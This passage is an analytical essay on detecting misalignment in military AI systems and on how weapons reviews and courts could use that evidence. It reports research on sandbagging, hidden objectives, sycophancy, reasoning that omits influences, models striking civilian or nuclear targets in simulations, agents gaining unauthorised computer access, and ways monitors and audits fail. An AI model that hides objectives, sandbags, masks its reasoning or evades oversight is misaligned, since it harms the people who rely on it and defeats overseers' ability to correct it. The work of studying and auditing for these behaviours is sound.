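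A launcher classifier turns an image into a number, keeps no memory of the last frame and has no plans, so many people will object that it cannot scheme. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, states that the only such weapons today are tools used by operators. If that is right, looking for hidden intentions in most weapons would waste time.

The objection is correct about scheming. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recognises total inability to cause a catastrophe as one way of arguing that an AI system is safe, and a simple classifier is a good candidate for that argument. But the argument only covers catastrophes, and a system far too limited to cause one can still attack a civilian vehicle such as a farm lorry.

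A system can behave differently in tests without scheming. The time-code version does so because of careless labelling, and an enemy could produce the same effect by tampering with the training images. A program also needs little intelligence to detect a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. This was fraud rather than misalignment, because the company's engineers intended it.

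The objection is also weaker for the planning assistants that armed forces are now adopting. The Dutch army is developing one called DefGPT, according to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025). *Digital Yes‐Men* (Kwik, 2025) examines the risk that such assistants will be sycophantic, adjusting their answers to the user's views even when those views are wrong. An officer who writes that he is inclined to bomb a bridge may receive a well-argued case for bombing it. Reviewers who ask neutral questions would miss this fault, but they could look for it by submitting the same facts twice, once with a stated preference for bombing the bridge and once with a preference for leaving it alone.

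Fujimoto and Benz cite more worrying behaviour from a 2025 simulation study of 12 language models, including GPT-4o and o1. Models deceived people without being instructed to, and in some cases launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. People might never give a model such powers, and models may behave differently in a real crisis. The results still refute the claim that no military AI could be misaligned in this way.

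The hidden behaviour that reviewers need to rule out should therefore depend on what the system can do. For the launcher classifier, they can concentrate on accidental cues in the images and on sabotage. For an assistant that reads orders, writes plans and can infer when people are testing it, they also have to consider whether its stated reasons are misleading.

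## How well explanations and other methods detect misalignment

To test whether a method detects misalignment, researchers usually plant a fault in an AI system and ask people who don't know about it to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count successes, misses and false alarms. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, but nobody knows how many accidental faults remain undiscovered.

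### A false cue that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built a classifier much like the netting version of the launcher classifier. They took X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate bone age, and pasted a hospital's tag onto every image from the youngest group. A network trained on these images learned to use the tag. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other images made it switch its prediction to the youngest group more than 85% of the time. They also tested a striped pattern and a blurred background as false cues, and repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

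They tested three types of explanation: heatmaps, concept scores, and rankings of the training images that had most influenced a result. Concept scores measure how strongly a feature that the user names, such as "stripes", pushes the network towards an answer.

When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at tagged images, the heatmaps highlighted it. But heatmaps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, often highlighted it too. The researchers compared heatmaps from the simplest method with a map marking only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The heatmaps scored 0.71 when the dog network was faulty and 0.76 when it was sound. A heatmap that highlights netting is therefore a reason to test the network on netting, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

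An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On those images, most of the heatmap methods produced noticeably different heatmaps for the faulty and sound networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But this difference is little help to an engineer who has no sound network for comparison. Heatmaps and concept scores also worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

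The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some of the participants about possible false cues. The median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), were:

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
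|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning. This is slightly harsh, because heatmaps and concept scores did lower people's ratings of the faulty network. But a weapons reviewer has to approve or reject, and a rating of 3 is neither. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty network, and concept scores work only if somebody has already thought of the relevant concept.

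*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may reveal false cues that nobody suspected. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. The disagreement is partly about what counts as revealing a cue, since a person looking at the explanations can miss a real statistical difference between them.

### Testing explanations by changing the input

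Language models also learn shortcuts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe one in Google's Gemma model. A user had asked it to explain a program containing a function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had misled it.

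An AI agent did most of this work. It searched a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and counted how often the behaviour recurred. In one investigation, a model had helped an employee covertly bypass safety review, and the agent traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An army would want to know if similar instructions had this effect on its planning assistant. A full investigation costs only a dollar or two.

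Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. A second AI model was given the original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The tools did not improve its predictions. This held for both main models studied and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it was one.

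Similar tools had helped in earlier experiments with planted behaviours, so success on planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. The editing method is also limited to investigating odd behaviour that somebody or something has already noticed. If a model behaves oddly only in wartime, the agent might have nothing to start from.

### Hidden objectives in language models

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to seek high scores from the software that grades its answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for the user, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts,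 did not.

One failure is weak evidence about the value of access, since the fourth team may have been unlucky. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the game. They produced 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, a kind of fault that a defence ministry would particularly want to find.

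With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped with the easiest models but, on average, made the investigator slightly less successful with the models trained most strongly against confessing. For the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

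One planted behaviour resembles the time-code version of the launcher classifier. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped to find this. Another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and this revealed the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. An army could use the same method to look for an assistant that treats its reviewers differently from other users.

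These figures overstate how well the investigator would do in a real review, because it was allowed ten guesses and could take for granted that every model was concealing something. A reviewer can't assume this, so false alarms matter too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included models that weren't concealing anything. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests, and a planning assistant that did this could appear too weak to need safeguards.

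One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless behaviors. Another team spent 160 person-hours examining the models and classified one correctly. It gave each of the three models that did not sandbag a probability above 90% of sandbagging, and wrote that it was confident the only model fit for use was Cedar, which was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and another model as not sandbagging, but it lost confidence in its earlier correct classification and finished with two of the five correct.

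Training on one correct answer to a test task did restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved the other models, so it couldn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that a game with so few models and one team of investigators cannot provide error rates. The investigators also faced people who were trying to fool them, as a hostile supplier might, whereas nobody would be trying to fool them if the misalignment arose by accident in training.

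A clean audit is only as reassuring as the audit's detection rate allows. Suppose an army thinks there is a 10% chance that its planning assistant has a hidden objective. An audit that finds 58% of such objectives, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The remaining chance is

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average detection rate across tools was 22%. If an audit with that rate finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden objective falls from 10% to 8%.

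### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer, and several experiments have measured how often this happens.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether models' reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. When a model switched to the hinted answer, showing that the hint had influenced it, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. In their results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it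 is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. When the hint appealed to sycophancy, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. An officer who reads a planning assistant's reasoning may therefore not learn that it made its recommendation because of his own preference.

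A keyword search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final answer in only 28.6%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although final answers are also shorter and omit many things without any intent to hide them. Either way, an army that stores only the final answers would lose much of the evidence. The measurements are rough, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

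Detecting misconduct doesn't require a full explanation of a system's behavior. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that for most practical purposes a system's reasoning needn't be faithful, as long as a person or a second AI model can tell from it whether, for example, the system will cause harm. It found that monitoring the reasoning worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. An inquiry into a single strike needs more, because it has to establish what actually produced a particular recommendation.

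*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time.

As of late 2026, monitoring models by reading their reasoning looks likely to become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better initial training improves the first ability, and later stages of training can increase the second. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*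 (2026) also reports that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. A weapons review that relies on someone reading an assistant's reasoning should therefore expire when the supplier replaces the model.

Monitoring also matters to lawyers outside the military. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including one in which OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

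### Civilian targets in simulated wars

Reviewers can also look for unlawful tendencies without asking for reasons. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air conflict with three language models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the listed actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

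| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

Each simulation involved 252 choices, so random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. The models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But the list named each target, so the civilian strikes they chose were not misidentifications like the classifier's. The only statistically significant difference in average counts was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

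The models' strikes also became more harmful to civilians as the conflict went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, based on past wars. The average estimate rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A reviewer who asked a model isolated questions could miss this increase.

Half of the actions on the list were strikes of some kind, which may have encouraged aggression, and there were no human players for comparison. The models tested are also well behind those available in late 2026. The main limitation for detecting misalignment is that the benchmark measures what models do but not why, so a model that spared every hospital because it recognised a test would get a perfect score. Drinkall collected the models' stated reasoning but left its analysis to future work. A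 bad score is easier to use, because a reviewer can reject an assistant that proposes bombing refugee camps without knowing why it does so.

### What evidence gathered for legal purposes could catch

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, divide the oversight of AI into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. Armed forces already have a legal process at each of these stages, in the weapons review, the officer's verification of targets, and the inquiry after a strike. The evidence they gather could expose some misalignment even though nobody collected it for that purpose:

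| Evidence | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Behaviour in the field that differs from behaviour in tests | Rare faults, and good advice given for bad reasons |
| Varied tests | Shortcuts that somebody thought to vary, such as netting | Behaviour that depends on a sign of testing present in every test |
| Design records | Badly specified objectives and careless labels | Goals that emerged in training without anyone specifying them |
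| New reviews after changes | Faults that an update introduced | Faults already present in the approved version |

For the launcher classifier, this evidence could be enough. Tests with and without netting would expose the netting version. The time-code version would pass every test on the range, but it marks almost any large lorry in the field, so a clerk who compared the figures would see that it flagged a far larger share of vehicles on patrol than on the range. Some of that difference could be real, because a district may contain more launchers than the range did, so analysts would have to identify a sample of the flagged vehicles by other means. The design records might reveal the fault sooner. If reviewers checked a hundred labels from each source of training images, they would find that staff had labelled ordinary lorries as launchers everywhere except on the range.

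None of this would require understanding the network, but someone would have to search the records for patterns. A fault that affects one lorry in a thousand would also stay hidden until the logs covered several thousand lorries and someone had established what each one was.

Misalignment is much harder to detect in the planning assistant. Analysts could look for sycophancy in the logs by comparing several hundred recommendations with the preferences officers had expressed beforehand. The assistant may have agreed with officers because they were right, however, so the analysts would have to resubmit some requests with the preference removed. Logs would be far less useful for discovering a hidden loyalty. If an assistant favoured another country's interests only slightly, each plan could look like a reasonable choice, such as one between two bridges.

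The design records for an assistant may belong to a company that won't release them. An army that rents a model may only be able to send it prompts, like the fourth team in the 2025 auditing game. Even complete records might not mention an objective that nobody intended. A new review that compares the versions before and after an update would find no difference if both had the same hidden objective.

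Varied tests become less informative when a model can recognise them. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that the absence of failures is then no longer strong evidence of robustness. It proposes also training a simple detector to tell from the model's internal activity whether the model is being tested or used. If the detector succeeds, the model has the information it would need to behave differently in tests. That is a reason to investigate the model but not to reject it, because exercises contain so many clues that a detector would probably succeed with almost any capable assistant, including an honest one.

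Reviewers could also copy the design of the auditing games. Before accepting the engineers' report that a classifier has no hidden shortcuts, reviewers could give the same engineers several other classifiers, some with a planted false cue and some without. If the engineers missed the planted cues, or reported false cues in classifiers that had none, reviewers would have reason to give little weight to their report on the original classifier.

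### Specialist evidence before a commander or a court

A tool that helps specialists find misalignment may still produce evidence that nobody else can use. Taylor, Black and colleagues tried to prevent this in their sandbagging game by requiring investigators to submit evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility to win. The investigators' detectors, which read the models' internal activity, correctly identified one of the sandbaggers but also gave false alarms. The investigators had trouble interpreting and checking the results and largely disregarded them. A judge can hardly be expected to rely on results that specialists largely disregarded.

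Some specialist evidence would be persuasive but misleading. In AuditBench, one tool adjusted the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The adjusted models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator found the planted behaviour in only 22.3% of runs, against 35.5% without the tool. A court could easily believe such a confession. A heatmap that highlights netting could similarly mislead a court, so lawyers should ask to see a heatmap made the same way from a network known to ignore netting.

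Courts could make much better use of experiments that change the input. A judge can understand a result such as "wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 after we changed two names", and an opposing expert can repeat the experiment. Erasing the netting from a stored frame and measuring the new score provides the same kind of evidence. The most successful tools in AuditBench also produced ordinary text, which lawyers can read, though they would need to see the unsuccessful attempts as well as the incriminating one.

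A commander can act on weaker evidence than a court, since grounding an aircraft doesn't require proof that it is faulty. But if a commander obeyed every warning, the results would depend heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the army had followed the sandbagging investigators' first conclusions, it would have wrongly rejected three models and put Cedar into service. A warning also has to include an instruction the commander can act on, such as "do not use this assistant to choose between targets until Thursday's test", and not just a reading such as "the detector reads 0.8".

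Even proof that an assistant has a hidden objective wouldn't show that the objective affected a particular strike, or that the officer who followed the assistant's advice could have known about it. If engineers discover in October that the assistant favours another country's interests, investigators would have to test whether that preference affected a strike in March. They would need to rerun the original request on the version used in March, with and without the detail that triggers the preference. They would have to do this many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.
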